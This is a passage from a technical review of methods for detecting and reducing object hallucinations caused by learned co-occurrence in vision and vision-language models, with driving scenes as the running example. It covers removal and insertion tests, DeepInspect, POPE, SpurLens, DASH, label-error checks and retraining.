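A picture with the traffic light still in it should score at least as high for "traffic light" as the picture with the light removed, no matter which other object is taken out of the first picture. Model B fails this condition because it scores 0.55 with the light present and 0.65 with it removed.

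The strict violation rate, V_min, is the share of pictures containing *c* in which the lowest S_c(I − k) is below S_c(I − c), meaning that removing some other object leaves a lower score for *c* than removing *c* itself. A milder version, V_mean, uses the average of the S_c(I − k) scores instead of the lowest. Over all classes, the classifier violated the strict condition in 34% of cases and the milder one in 24%. The strict rate probably overstates the problem in crowded pictures, where one influential object among many is enough for a violation.

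High accuracy on a class did not guarantee few violations of the strict condition. The classifier had an average precision of 0.88 for computer mice, yet it broke the condition in more than 90% of the pictures with a mouse. It had high precision and few violations for zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look distinctive.

A violation can occur without a false report, because the condition compares two scores without checking either against the threshold. In one example, however, the classifier seems to have made both errors. Its score for "keyboard" was 4.67 after Shetty and colleagues erased the keyboard, and 1.99 when they erased the monitors instead. If these are raw scores, as their size suggests, they correspond to probabilities of 99% and 88%.

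The second experiment used UperNet, a segmentation model trained on ADE20K. Shetty and colleagues erased objects from 90 classes and measured the effect on all 140, which gave a matrix with one entry for each pair:

AR(c, k) = pictures in which erasing *k* changes the IoU of *c* by at least α ÷ pictures that contain both *c* and *k*

Here α is a fixed threshold for a meaningful change. Most entries were close to zero, but a few were high. Erasing a plant affected the pot in 50% of pictures, which the researchers considered harmless because an empty pot looks like a trash can. Erasing cars affected the road in 21% of pictures and the sidewalk in 22%. The researchers called this dependence potentially catastrophic for self-driving cars. This model produced the false sidewalk described earlier, which appeared only after the car was erased.

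The 22% also includes real sidewalks that the model stopped labeling and pictures in which its labels improved, so it is not a rate of false sidewalks. Labels improved for some pairs (erasing lamps helped the model label ceiling lights), but most of the changes were for the worse.

### Streets without cars

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The table shows the IoU for the original model and for a version retrained on edited pictures.

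| Model and class | With cars (258 pictures) | Without cars (149 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, road | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Retrained, road | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Original, sidewalk | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Retrained, sidewalk | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The original model did far worse on sidewalks in pictures without cars. These pictures had not been inpainted, so editing flaws cannot be the reason. But streets without cars may differ in other ways. Some may be country lanes or footpaths, where any model would have trouble finding the edge of the road.

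On the same 149 pictures without cars, the retrained model's sidewalk score was 0.06 higher than the original model's, while on pictures with cars it was 0.02 lower. Differences between the streets cannot explain the gain, so the original model's lower score without cars probably came at least partly from its reliance on context. The retrained model still scored 0.19 lower without cars than with them. This gap could come from the pictures without cars being harder, from a dependence that retraining did not remove, or from both.

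### Retraining on edited pictures

To retrain the classifier, Shetty and colleagues added pictures with one object erased and removed that object from the labels. With randomly chosen objects, strict violations fell only from 34% to 32%. A second version added a penalty for breaking the condition:

penalty = Σ_c max[0, S_c(I − c) − min_k S_c(I − k)]

The penalty is zero when the lowest score with the object present is at least as high as the score without it. This version reduced strict violations to 25% and milder ones to 14%, without lowering average precision on ordinary COCO pictures. For computer mice, strict violations fell from 95% to less than 36%.

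This fall is partly a result of training for the test, because the penalty targets what the test measures and the same inpainter made the training and test pictures. UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual situations, is a fairer measure. The original classifier's mean average precision on UnRel was 0.50. Random erasing alone raised it to 0.54, while the version with the penalty, which had improved most on edited pictures, reached only 0.52.

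For the segmentation model, they also penalized labelling the filled area as the erased class. The largest effect of erasing any one class fell from 21% to 9% for roads and from 22% to 14% for sidewalks. Mean IoU across all classes rose slightly, from 0.377 to 0.385.

Edited pictures can also substitute for variety missing from the training data. In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, a model trained only on pictures with at least two of these classes scored 0.52 on pictures with just one. Adding edited pictures raised this to 0.65, close to the 0.67 of a model trained on both kinds of picture. But when the training data included both kinds, adding edited pictures reduced the overall score from 0.77 to 0.74.

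### Traces of the edit

The main objection to the test is that the model may react to the edit rather than to the missing object. Shetty and colleagues replied that if flaws in the filling disturbed the model, erasing any object should have affected many classes, but their matrix was mostly empty. They also mirrored the mask left to right, so that the inpainter filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the picture and left the car in place. The output barely changed.

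The mirrored mask is a good control, but the researchers showed it only for a few examples. A tester should apply it to every picture and compare the rates. For instance, if erasing cars changed the sidewalk in 22% of pictures and filling the mirrored area changed it in 5%, the cars would account for about 17 percentage points. The mirrored area should not contain a labelled object, because filling it would remove that object.

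The choice of filling also affects the result. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put plain ovals on photographs of roads and prompted the detector Grounding DINO to find any "object on the street". It detected 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones. When an inpainter had replaced the real object with clean background, it detected nothing there in any of 21 pictures. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the true rate of false detections were 10%, the chance of finding none in 21 pictures would still be about one in nine.

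A blank patch can also affect the features a model computes for an object the tester left alone. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested models that search for pictures of a given object. When everything around the object was blank, the models mixed the blank area into the object's features. In failed searches, the resulting features were more similar to those of pictures of plain backgrounds than to those of pictures of the object.

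Generative inpainters avoid leaving a blank patch where an object was removed, but *SmartEraser* (2025) notes that new objects occasionally appear there. An inpainter trained on street photographs might fill the space above a junction with another traffic light, because it has learned the same association that might lead a detector to report one. The detector would then be right to report a light, so a person has to check the edited pictures.

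Generative editors may also change pixels outside the mask, and a model may detect these changes even when people can't see them. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to separate edited photographs from originals. With features from the second layer onward, the classifier rated a random edited picture as more likely to be edited than a random original about 90% of the time. In a related test, features from an area far from the edit worked as well as features from the edited area, so the traces probably covered the whole picture. One remedy is to copy only the filled area back into the original photograph, which leaves every other pixel unchanged.

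Another check is to repeat the test with a different inpainting program. If the effect of erasing cars disappeared, the likely cause would be how the first program filled in the erased area. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this check for 1,306 edited scenes, and its main result, a gap between people and models, remained.

### Shadows, large objects and real pairs

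Removal can also be incomplete. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten programs that erase objects from video. Eight of them scored lower for removing an object's side effects, such as shadows and reflections, than for removing the object itself. If a car's shadow stays on the road, the model still has evidence of a car, so the test would tend to understate how much the model depends on cars.

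Large objects are even harder to remove, because the inpainter has to fill in most of the scene. Shetty and colleagues erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture. When they randomly chose which objects to erase for the segmentation training, including many large ones, the mean IoU fell from 0.377 to 0.320, which they attributed to poor inpainting. A bus directly ahead at a junction may therefore be too large to test, although it may influence the model more than any other vehicle.

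Pairs of real pictures avoid both problems. Ekin and colleagues filmed 90 scenes from a tripod, removed the object by hand and filmed again straight away. A developer could do the same from a parked test car at a quiet crossing, with and without people standing there. This would keep the shadows natural and also work for large vehicles. Light and clouds can still change between recordings, so the tester should include pairs in which nothing has moved.

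A simulator gives even closer control. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used CARLA to make pictures that are identical except for one feature of the scene. However, a model may behave differently on simulated pictures than on real ones.

### Removal tests for vision-language models

To test a vision-language model (VLM), the tester asks it the same question before and after removing an object from the picture. For *BEAF* (2024), Moon, Nam and colleagues made 1,727 edited pictures from 500 COCO photographs. Annotators cleaned up leftover shadows and fragments, because even a cat's tail could reveal what had been removed.

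Two of their measures are relevant to false reports. The first is the share of questions about an erased object to which the model correctly answered "yes" before the edit and still answered "yes" afterwards. The second, which they call indecision, is the share of questions about the other objects that the model answered correctly for one picture and incorrectly for the other.

Indecision is closer to a test of association, but it counts changes in both directions. Suppose a street has no traffic light, and a model's answer to whether there is one changes from "yes" to "no" after the tester erases the cars. The new answer is correct, but the change counts as indecision, just as a new error would. To measure false reports, a tester should count these "yes" to "no" changes separately, using only questions about objects absent from the original picture.

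Recent models still often report something that an editor has erased. Luo and colleagues removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from each of 452 general photographs and asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible.

| Model | Correct when the part was present | Reported the part after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 45.8% |
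| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 53.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 60.4% |

These four include the best and the worst of the nine. Three people who did not know which pictures were edited answered correctly for 98% of the edited ones, so the pictures were clear enough to tell whether the part was there. Grounding DINO did even worse than the VLMs. At its usual threshold, it reported the part in 90.0% of the originals and 89.2% of the edited pictures.

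As in the DelftBikes experiment, the rest of the object may have prompted these errors, but Luo and colleagues did not alter it to test this. A bicycle is also much more strongly linked to its handlebar than a pedestrian is to a traffic light, so the error rates do not apply to junctions.

### Removing objects from a driving model's view

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1, a model that outputs a driving path and belongs to the same family as Alpamayo v1.5. They used Google's Gemini image editor to make 3,062 edited pictures from 210 nuScenes scenes, each with one object missing, and ran the model on the original and edited pictures.

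The model produces several possible paths for each picture. Panda and colleagues averaged them and measured how far the average path moved when an object disappeared:

AD = (1 ÷ T) Σₜ |p′ₜ − pₜ|

Here pₜ is the position at time step *t* on the original average path, p′ₜ is the position after the edit, and T is the number of steps.

| Erased object | Number | Mean change in path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
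| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Traffic lights had more effect than cars despite their small size in the picture. Erasing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green light. The colour was clear for only 119 of the lights.

The results for individual objects were unstable. When Panda and colleagues ran the test three times with different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three. A tester should therefore repeat each run several times and also measure how far the path moves between runs on the same picture. The published tables do not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.35-metre shift for cars is random variation.

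*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases the object that a model gives as the reason for its action, then compares the resulting change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

Neither test isolates a false association. A car should change its path when a red light disappears, so a large effect may be correct behaviour. The traffic lights in the study by Panda and colleagues also came from a detector, YOLOv8, because nuScenes has no boxes for them. Some of the 531 may have been false detections. If so, erasing the cars and pedestrians around them and running YOLOv8 again would test whether association had produced the boxes.

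### Adding an object instead

The reverse test adds objects. A tester could take a photograph of an empty street without traffic lights, insert a few pedestrians and cars, and see whether the score for "traffic light" rises. An advantage over removal is that the street never had a light, so no remnant of one can explain a detection.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed that adding an object to a picture can change what a detector detects elsewhere in it. They pasted objects into COCO photographs at many positions and compared the boxes for everything else. By a fairly loose standard, the boxes changed at 20.6% of positions. Where the pasted object covered none of the original objects, they still changed at 4.5%. Some changes were new false detections. In one picture, the detector labelled a pasted cow's foot a remote control when it was near a television.

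Association is only one explanation for such changes. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, and the detector can mix their features with those of neighbouring objects. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap a stronger one, so a weaker box can appear when a pasted object covers whatever produced the stronger one.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) automated the test for eight detectors by inserting an object into a picture. The test ignored whether the detector found the inserted object, which might look unnatural, and required all other detections to stay the same. In a preliminary trial, inserting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, while inserting it at random positions caused 1,454. In one street scene, the detector no longer found a rider and several cars after the program added a vehicle.

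The larger effect at close range suggests that much of the disturbance was local and had little to do with which objects usually appear together. To distinguish local disturbance from learned association, a tester could insert a pedestrian in one copy of the picture and a trash can of similar size at the same spot in another. If only the pedestrian raises the score for "traffic light", the kind of object matters and not just the edit.

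Generative models now make such insertions more realistic, but insertions still fail more often than removals. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of roadside traffic scenes, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of removals and 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle has to be in the right lane, face the right way, have the right size and lighting, and touch the ground. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) trained an editor for crowded driving scenes on 255,000 images covering 13 object categories. The editor can insert, remove or replace an object from a written instruction.

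Engineers mostly use these edits to test how a system responds to the edited object itself. *AutoMT* (2025) adds pedestrians and signs to real driving pictures and checks whether the system's speed and steering respond correctly. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved, copied, rotated and recoloured traffic lights, and also simulated bad weather and camera faults. On the altered pictures, the mean average precision of four traffic-light detectors fell by 39.8%.

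Lu and colleagues changed the lights or the image quality but not the cars and pedestrians, so that drop does not measure association. But their program moves a light by cutting it out, filling the gap and pasting the light somewhere else. Skipping the pasting step for every light would turn a picture of an ordinary junction into one with the same context but no lights. No one seems to have published how often traffic-light detectors report a light in such pictures.

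When a vehicle also uses lidar, the tester has to edit the lidar data as well as the camera picture. Otherwise, the lidar would still measure empty road where the tester had added a pedestrian. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that inserts an object at a chosen position in both the picture and the lidar data. To remove a car, the tester would have to erase it from the picture and replace its lidar points with those of the road and buildings behind it.

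## Finding which pairs of objects a model has linked

An object-removal test can show whether cars lead a model to report traffic lights, but only if someone thinks to test cars. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs, and the object that prompts a false report may not have a label. To find links that nobody suspected, a developer can compare the model's internal activations for different classes, or search for pictures in which the model reports an absent object.

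### Comparing classes inside a classifier

*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepInspect, a tool for a customer who receives a finished image classifier and has many unlabeled pictures. The customer needs access to the classifier's *neurons*, the units that each compute a number from the picture. A neuron is active if its number is above 0.5.

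DeepInspect groups the pictures by the classes that the classifier reports. For each neuron N and class C, it then calculates

P(N | C) = pictures of class C that activate N ÷ all pictures of class C

These probabilities form an activation profile for the class. The distance between the profiles of two classes, *a* and *b*, is

Δ(a, b) = √( Σ_N [P(N | a) − P(N | b)]² )

Here is an example with invented numbers and only three neurons.

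| Neuron | Person | Traffic light | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The distance between person and traffic light is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.30, while the distance between person and giraffe is about 1.00. A short distance suggests that the classifier may confuse the two classes. DeepInspect lists every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average.

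To check such a list, Tian and colleagues used labelled pictures to count real errors. In a "type 2" error, the picture contains only one of the two objects but the classifier reports both:

type 2 score(a, b) = ½ [ P(reports both | only a present) + P(reports both | only b present) ]

Suppose 1,000 pictures contain people but no traffic light, and the classifier reports both in 60 of them (6%). Another 200 pictures contain a traffic light but no people, and it reports both in 4 of them (2%). The type 2 score is the average of the two rates, 4%. A tester should keep the rates separate, because the average doesn't show which object is falsely reported more often, and a false traffic light affects a car differently from a false pedestrian.

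Tian and colleagues ran DeepInspect on a COCO classifier with 26,560 neurons. They counted a pair as truly confused if its type 2 score was more than one standard deviation above the average, and 178 of the 3,160 pairs met that threshold.

| List | Pairs listed | Truly confused | Share of the 178 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closest 1% of pairs | 31 | 31 | 17% |
| All pairs below DeepInspect's cut-off | 394 | 138 | 78% |
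| Random pairs | 394 | 22 | 12% |

The short list had no false alarms but missed most of the confused pairs. On the longer list, only 35% of the pairs were truly confused. The cut-offs are also relative to the average pair, so even an excellent classifier would usually have some pairs flagged as confused.

The COCO errors pictured in the paper involve household objects. The classifier reported a mouse beside a keyboard when there was no mouse, and a microwave where there was only an oven. The type 2 score was 23% for baseball bat and baseball glove. The paper also reports that three classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset confused a road pair, automobile and truck. Each CIFAR-10 picture has only one label, so those classifiers mistook one vehicle for the other and did not report a second object that was absent. The paper mentions car, person and traffic light together only as an example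 of the labels a picture might have. Tian and colleagues released a list of the errors they found and their code, so a developer can look up road pairs in the list or use the code to calculate their scores.

It is unclear how much this method adds to counting which objects appear together. A photograph of a keyboard and a mouse contributes to both objects' profiles and brings them closer, even if the classifier makes no mistake. On the training pictures, the rank correlation between distance and co-occurrence reached 0.96 in absolute value, compared with only 0.55 between distance and real confusion. Tian and colleagues point out that cups and chairs often appear together but have distinct profiles, because many pictures show one without the other. But they did not compare DeepInspect with a list of the pairs that most often appear together, only with random lists and a method based on the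 classifier's final layer.

DeepInspect also has a bias score, which measures how differently the classifier treats two classes in relation to a third, *c*:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| ÷ [Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b)]

In the example above, traffic light is 0.30 from person and 0.75 from giraffe, so the score is 0.45 ÷ 1.05 = 0.43. The same calculation with person and car would suggest which of them the classifier links more closely to traffic lights. Tian and colleagues averaged this score over all third classes, and 24 of the 32 top-ranked COCO pairs did differ in their error rates.

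### Asking about absent objects

Testers can question a model even if they cannot inspect its neurons. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE because earlier results had depended on how researchers worded their instructions and had favoured short descriptions. POPE uses questions about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", which have only one correct answer.

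According to Neuhaus and Hein, POPE has three questions about present objects and three about absent ones for each photograph. The frequent companions are the three absent COCO classes that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

POPE is still widely used. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) evaluated its correction method on more than 20,000 POPE questions from three collections of pictures. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the questions about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture as the hardest, and says they target a model's reliance on language priors. However, the question doesn't mention the objects in the picture, so they can affect the answer only through the picture itself.

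POPE is of limited use for finding unknown links because it tests only pairs that are already common in the labels. HalluScope chooses its pairs by pointwise mutual information, but also from a fixed list. Neither test could reveal that a model reports traffic lights near bus stops if nobody had labelled the bus stops.

### Looking for cues with SpurLens

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed a search that is not limited to labelled pairs. It looks for *cues*, objects whose presence makes a model more likely to report something else. To find cues for a false traffic light, it works as follows:

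1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects that often appear near traffic lights. Further questions remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of a traffic light.
2. A detector called OWLv2, which can search for any object named in words, scores every picture for each cue. The pictures must not contain a traffic light.
3. For each cue, the tester takes the 100 pictures with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest.
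4. The tester asks the VLM in three different wordings whether each picture contains a traffic light, and compares the two groups:

gap = P("yes" | cue present, no light) − P("yes" | cue absent, no light)

The strongest cue is the one with the largest gap between how often the model wrongly answers "yes" when the cue is present and when it is absent. For example, if the model wrongly answers "yes" for 12% of pictures with a crosswalk and 2% of pictures without one, the gap is 10 percentage points.

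Hosseini and colleagues tested five VLMs on COCO. The table shows the average rate of false "yes" answers across 76 classes, each paired with its strongest cue, and the result for traffic lights. GPT-4o-mini answered questions about 50 pictures per group instead of 100.

| Model | False "yes", cue present | False "yes", cue absent | Strongest cue for a traffic light | Gap for traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
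| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% | 1.8% | Bus stop | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | Bicycle rack | 5.7 points |
| Llama-3.2 | 18.1% | 3.8% | Crosswalk | 10.7 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.8% | 2.7% | Bus stop | 7.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | Crosswalk | 8.7 points |

None of these cues for traffic lights is a COCO class, so a search limited to pairs of labelled objects would have missed them. The effect also occurs outside yes-or-no questions. When asked to describe pictures in detail, Qwen2-VL mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of descriptions when the picture contained the cue and 1.4% when it did not.

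The gaps for individual objects are probably overestimates, because SpurLens reports the largest of many gaps. Suppose a model has a false "yes" rate of 5% whatever the cue, and the tester compares two groups of 100 pictures for each of 16 unrelated cues. The largest gap would typically be about 5 points by chance. The 5.7-point gap for bicycle racks could therefore be due to chance, but the 10.7-point gap for crosswalks is harder to explain that way.

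In a related test of missed objects, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the pictures at random to see how large a gap chance could produce. For Qwen2-VL, the largest of 16 random gaps averaged 8.7 points, compared with 15.2 points for SpurLens. A simple way to keep chance from inflating the gap would be to choose the cue using half of the pictures and measure its gap on the other half.

In that test of missed objects, a street sign was the strongest cue for traffic lights in all five models. Their recognition rate for traffic lights was 21 to 35 percentage points lower in pictures without a street sign.

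### Pedestrians and a deleted traffic light

Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the object from pictures by removing the small squares that covered it before the VLM's encoder processed them. They then compared these pictures with and without each cue.

After the traffic lights were deleted from the pictures, Qwen2-VL wrongly reported a light 18.3 percentage points more often in pictures with pedestrians than in those without. Pedestrians were its strongest cue, while Llama-3.2's was a crosswalk (21.1 points) and LLaVA-1.6's was a curb (23.3 points).

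This is rare evidence that directly concerns pedestrians and traffic lights, although the pictures are general photographs. It does not prove that the pedestrians caused the errors, because the two groups contain different pictures, and those with pedestrians may also have more crosswalks, poles and unlabelled traffic lights. Deleting the pedestrians from the same pictures and repeating the test would separate their effect from that of the rest of the scene. The study did not test for false detections of pedestrians, because Hosseini and colleagues considered the class "person" too broad.

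They also asked the models about completely black pictures, which measures the language prior alone. Averaged over COCO objects, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 5.5% of the time, Llama-3.2 4.0% and LLaVA-1.6 never. When they deleted the objects but left the strongest cue in place, the rates were 35.3%, 34.8% and 40.0%. Most of these errors therefore depended on what remained in the picture, though deleting squares gives the model an unusual input that may itself raise the rate.

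Warning a model about a cue does not reliably help. In a test on ImageNet, another collection of general pictures, the researchers worded the question to name the strongest cue and warn that it did not necessarily indicate the object. When the cue was present, false "yes" answers fell from 9.5% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL, but only from 11.0% to 10.3% for Llama-3.2.

### Searching millions of pictures with DASH

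SpurLens relies on a language model to suggest the cue. *DASH*, by Neuhaus and Hein with Maximilian Augustin, searches for pictures that cause a false "yes" without specifying the possible causes in advance. It searches ReLAION-5B, an index of billions of pictures from the web.

The search starts with a language model, Llama 3.1-70B, which writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might prompt a false report of the object. In the simpler version, these descriptions serve directly as search queries. In the other version, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and an optimizer adjusts the generator's input to make this loss as small as possible:

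loss = −log P("yes" | picture, question) − log [1 − P(object | picture)]

The first probability comes from the VLM under test and the second from OWLv2. The second term prevents the optimizer from adding the object. If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and OWLv2 scores the object at 0.05, the loss is 0.16. If adding the object raised these values to 0.99 and 0.90, the loss would be 2.31.

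The researchers used the generated pictures only as queries, retrieving the 20 most similar real pictures for each one, which gave 1,000 candidates per object. They kept a picture only if the VLM reported the object and OWLv2 did not. For every picture they kept, they retrieved 50 similar ones, leaving out near duplicates, and repeated the test to see whether the error was systematic. They then clustered the pictures that still caused a false "yes".

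The researchers searched for 380 kinds of object, including all 80 COCO classes, which cover cars, people and traffic lights. Across three VLMs (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT), they found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 pictures. For PaliGemma, the text queries led to 1,892 clusters and the generated pictures to 3,895.

Some clusters were easy to explain, such as waterfalls that a model reported as dams. The search with generated pictures also found clusters that were harder to explain, such as cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet that the same model reported as dams.

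A cluster of errors shows that they are systematic, but not that association caused them. PaliGemma reported baobab trees as sausages, more likely because their shapes are similar than because the two often appear together. If a search on road pictures found a cluster of false traffic lights at crossings, the tester would still need to edit the pictures to find out whether the people, the crosswalk or a lamp caused them.

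### Whether the same pictures mislead other models

The researchers next tested the pictures on models that were not used in the search. The table shows how often seven models falsely reported the object in pictures found for other models, and how often they recognised objects that were present.

| Model | False "yes" on DASH pictures | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
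| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models share a language model and differ in their encoders, so the encoder affects the error rate. The language model also affects it. On the pictures found for PaliGemma with generated queries, LLaVA-NeXT made errors on 43% with the language model Vicuna and on 22% with Llama 3.0, with the same encoder. In both comparisons, the model with more false reports also recognised more of the objects that were present, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to answer "yes".

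Pictures that misled one model are a useful first test for another, but a poor substitute for a new search. More than 80% of the pictures did not mislead Qwen2-VL, which may have other weaknesses that a search on older models would not reveal.

Whether a model repeats a false detection also depends on how the question is worded. Across 11 wordings, PaliGemma repeated its false "yes" on an average of 72% of the pictures found for it, but the rate was 31% with "Is OBJ in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. A developer should therefore search with the question that the vehicle's software will use.

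The researchers built a test called DASH-B from pictures that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. Two people confirmed that each of its 1,341 negative pictures did not contain the object the model is asked about. PaliGemma 2 wrongly reported the object in 59% of these pictures, compared with 3% of the questions about absent objects in the POPE test. LLaVA-OneVision did so in 40% and 4%, respectively. The DASH-B pictures were chosen because they misled models, so the higher rates do not predict how often a model would make errors on an ordinary drive.

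### When the supposed error is in the labels

All of these tests rely on correct labels for absent objects, and existing labels are often wrong. DASH rechecked 137 POPE answers in which PaliGemma had apparently reported an absent object. The object was in the picture in 35 cases and another 31 were ambiguous, which left 71 clear errors, about half the count based on the official labels.

The researchers also checked 3,800 pictures that their own search had found for PaliGemma. Only 5.2% contained the object, and 7.8% were ambiguous. These shares were low because the researchers had discarded any picture in which OWLv2 found even weak evidence of the object.

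Label errors make up a larger share of measured errors as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about objects labeled absent, but 20 of the objects are visible and every model correctly reports them. A weak model that makes 200 real errors appears to make 220, so label errors are 9% of the total. A strong model that makes 20 real errors appears to make 40, and half of those are label errors.

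Missing labels can also look like a learned association. An unlabelled traffic light is more likely in a picture with a crosswalk than in one without, so correct answers wrongly counted as false detections could widen the gap that SpurLens measures. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often leaves them unlabelled, but they kept traffic lights and cars.

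Ma (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, relabelled 80,000 COCO pictures for five classes, including cars, people and traffic lights. Repeating the SpurLens test with those labels would show how much of the gap for traffic lights remains.

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, 2024) presents a method for finding suspicious labels, which calculates a detector's loss for each object and flags the cases where the output and the label disagree most. The method found errors in the driving datasets BDD100K and KITTI, and in COCO. A confident false traffic light would produce the same kind of disagreement as a missing label, so a person has to look at each flagged picture.

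### Running the searches on road pictures

A developer with labelled driving data may not need a special tool to check the known classes. The ten bounding-box classes in BDD100K form only 45 pairs. The developer can run the detector on all pictures without a traffic light and compare how often it falsely detects one with and without pedestrians present, then do the same for every other pair in both directions. Special tools are more useful for footage without labels and for cues that have no class of their own, such as bus stops.

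| Search | Access needed | What it would miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInspect | Neuron activations and unlabelled pictures | Harmless co-occurrence with a real error |
| Existence questions, as in POPE | Answers and complete labels | Cues without labels |
| SpurLens | Answers and pictures known to lack the object | Cues that the language model does not propose |
| DASH, text queries | Answers and a large pool of pictures | Scenes unlike those in the descriptions |
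| DASH, generated pictures | The model's internal calculations and a large pool of pictures | Errors that the checking detector also makes |

DeepInspect would have trouble with cars because nearly every picture in BDD100K contains one. The profile for "car" would be almost the average of all pictures, so it would be close to the profile of any other common class, whether or not the model confused the two. For a detector, a developer could try building the profiles from the features inside each box, so that a picture of a busy street would not make the profiles of all its classes more similar.

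SpurLens would be easier to adapt. BDD100K has 34,973 labelled pictures without a labelled traffic light, and a language model could propose cues such as crosswalks, bus stops and people waiting at the kerb. For a detector, a traffic-light box above the reporting threshold would count as a "yes". SpurLens scores a cue by its single most confident box, so it cannot distinguish one car from twenty. Counting the cars would solve this.

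DASH needs a much larger pool of images, such as a fleet's recorded drives. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 50 errors in a row may all come from one lamp on one street. The developer should count a cluster as systematic only if it includes images from many different places.

A more serious weakness is that DASH uses a detector to check that the object is absent, and discards every picture in which the detector finds it. If the detector and the model being tested had both learned to report traffic lights at busy crossings, DASH would discard the pictures that show the false detections the developer wanted to find. An accurate map of traffic lights would be a better check because it does not depend on the camera image.

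DeepInspect, DASH and SpurLens were first tested on general pictures. Of the experiments described here, only Schubert's used driving datasets, and that was a search for label errors rather than learned links.

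## Changing the training to weaken a link between objects

If a test shows that cars and pedestrians lead a model to report traffic lights that aren't there, the most direct remedy is to train it on more pictures of streets that have cars and pedestrians but no light. A team can also give these pictures more weight in training, or change the model so that it relies less on context. Any of these changes can make the model miss real lights.

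### Adding pictures of companions without the object

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Of 1,000 frames with cars and pedestrians, 600 also had a traffic light, and a vague shape in such a frame raised the probability of a light to 75%. Suppose the team adds 1,000 training frames with cars and pedestrians but no light. The share with a light falls to 30%, and the same shape now gives a probability of only 46%, below the 50% threshold. On the original frames, this removes the 40 false reports but also 120 correct ones.

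This assumes the model learns nothing from the new pictures except that traffic lights are less common. If it also learns to tell a traffic light from a wall lamp, both error rates can fall.

*Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026) describes an experiment on roads in Berlin with a detector trained to find barriers, traffic cones and the upright panels that mark roadworks. At first, only 10% of the training pictures had no roadwork objects, and the detector made many false reports. The researchers ran it on about 20 hours of recorded driving and checked by hand the roughly 100,000 frames in which it had reported something. They found more than 3,200 problem frames and added them to the training set as pictures without roadwork objects, which raised the share of such pictures to over 60%. The detector trained with this larger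 share made over 80% fewer false reports and missed 25% fewer objects than one trained with 10%.

The fall in false reports is probably larger than it would be on new roads. The researchers chose the extra frames because an earlier version of the detector had failed on them, and they put some of these frames in the test set. They also did not examine what caused the errors, so the result does not show that the training weakened a link between objects.

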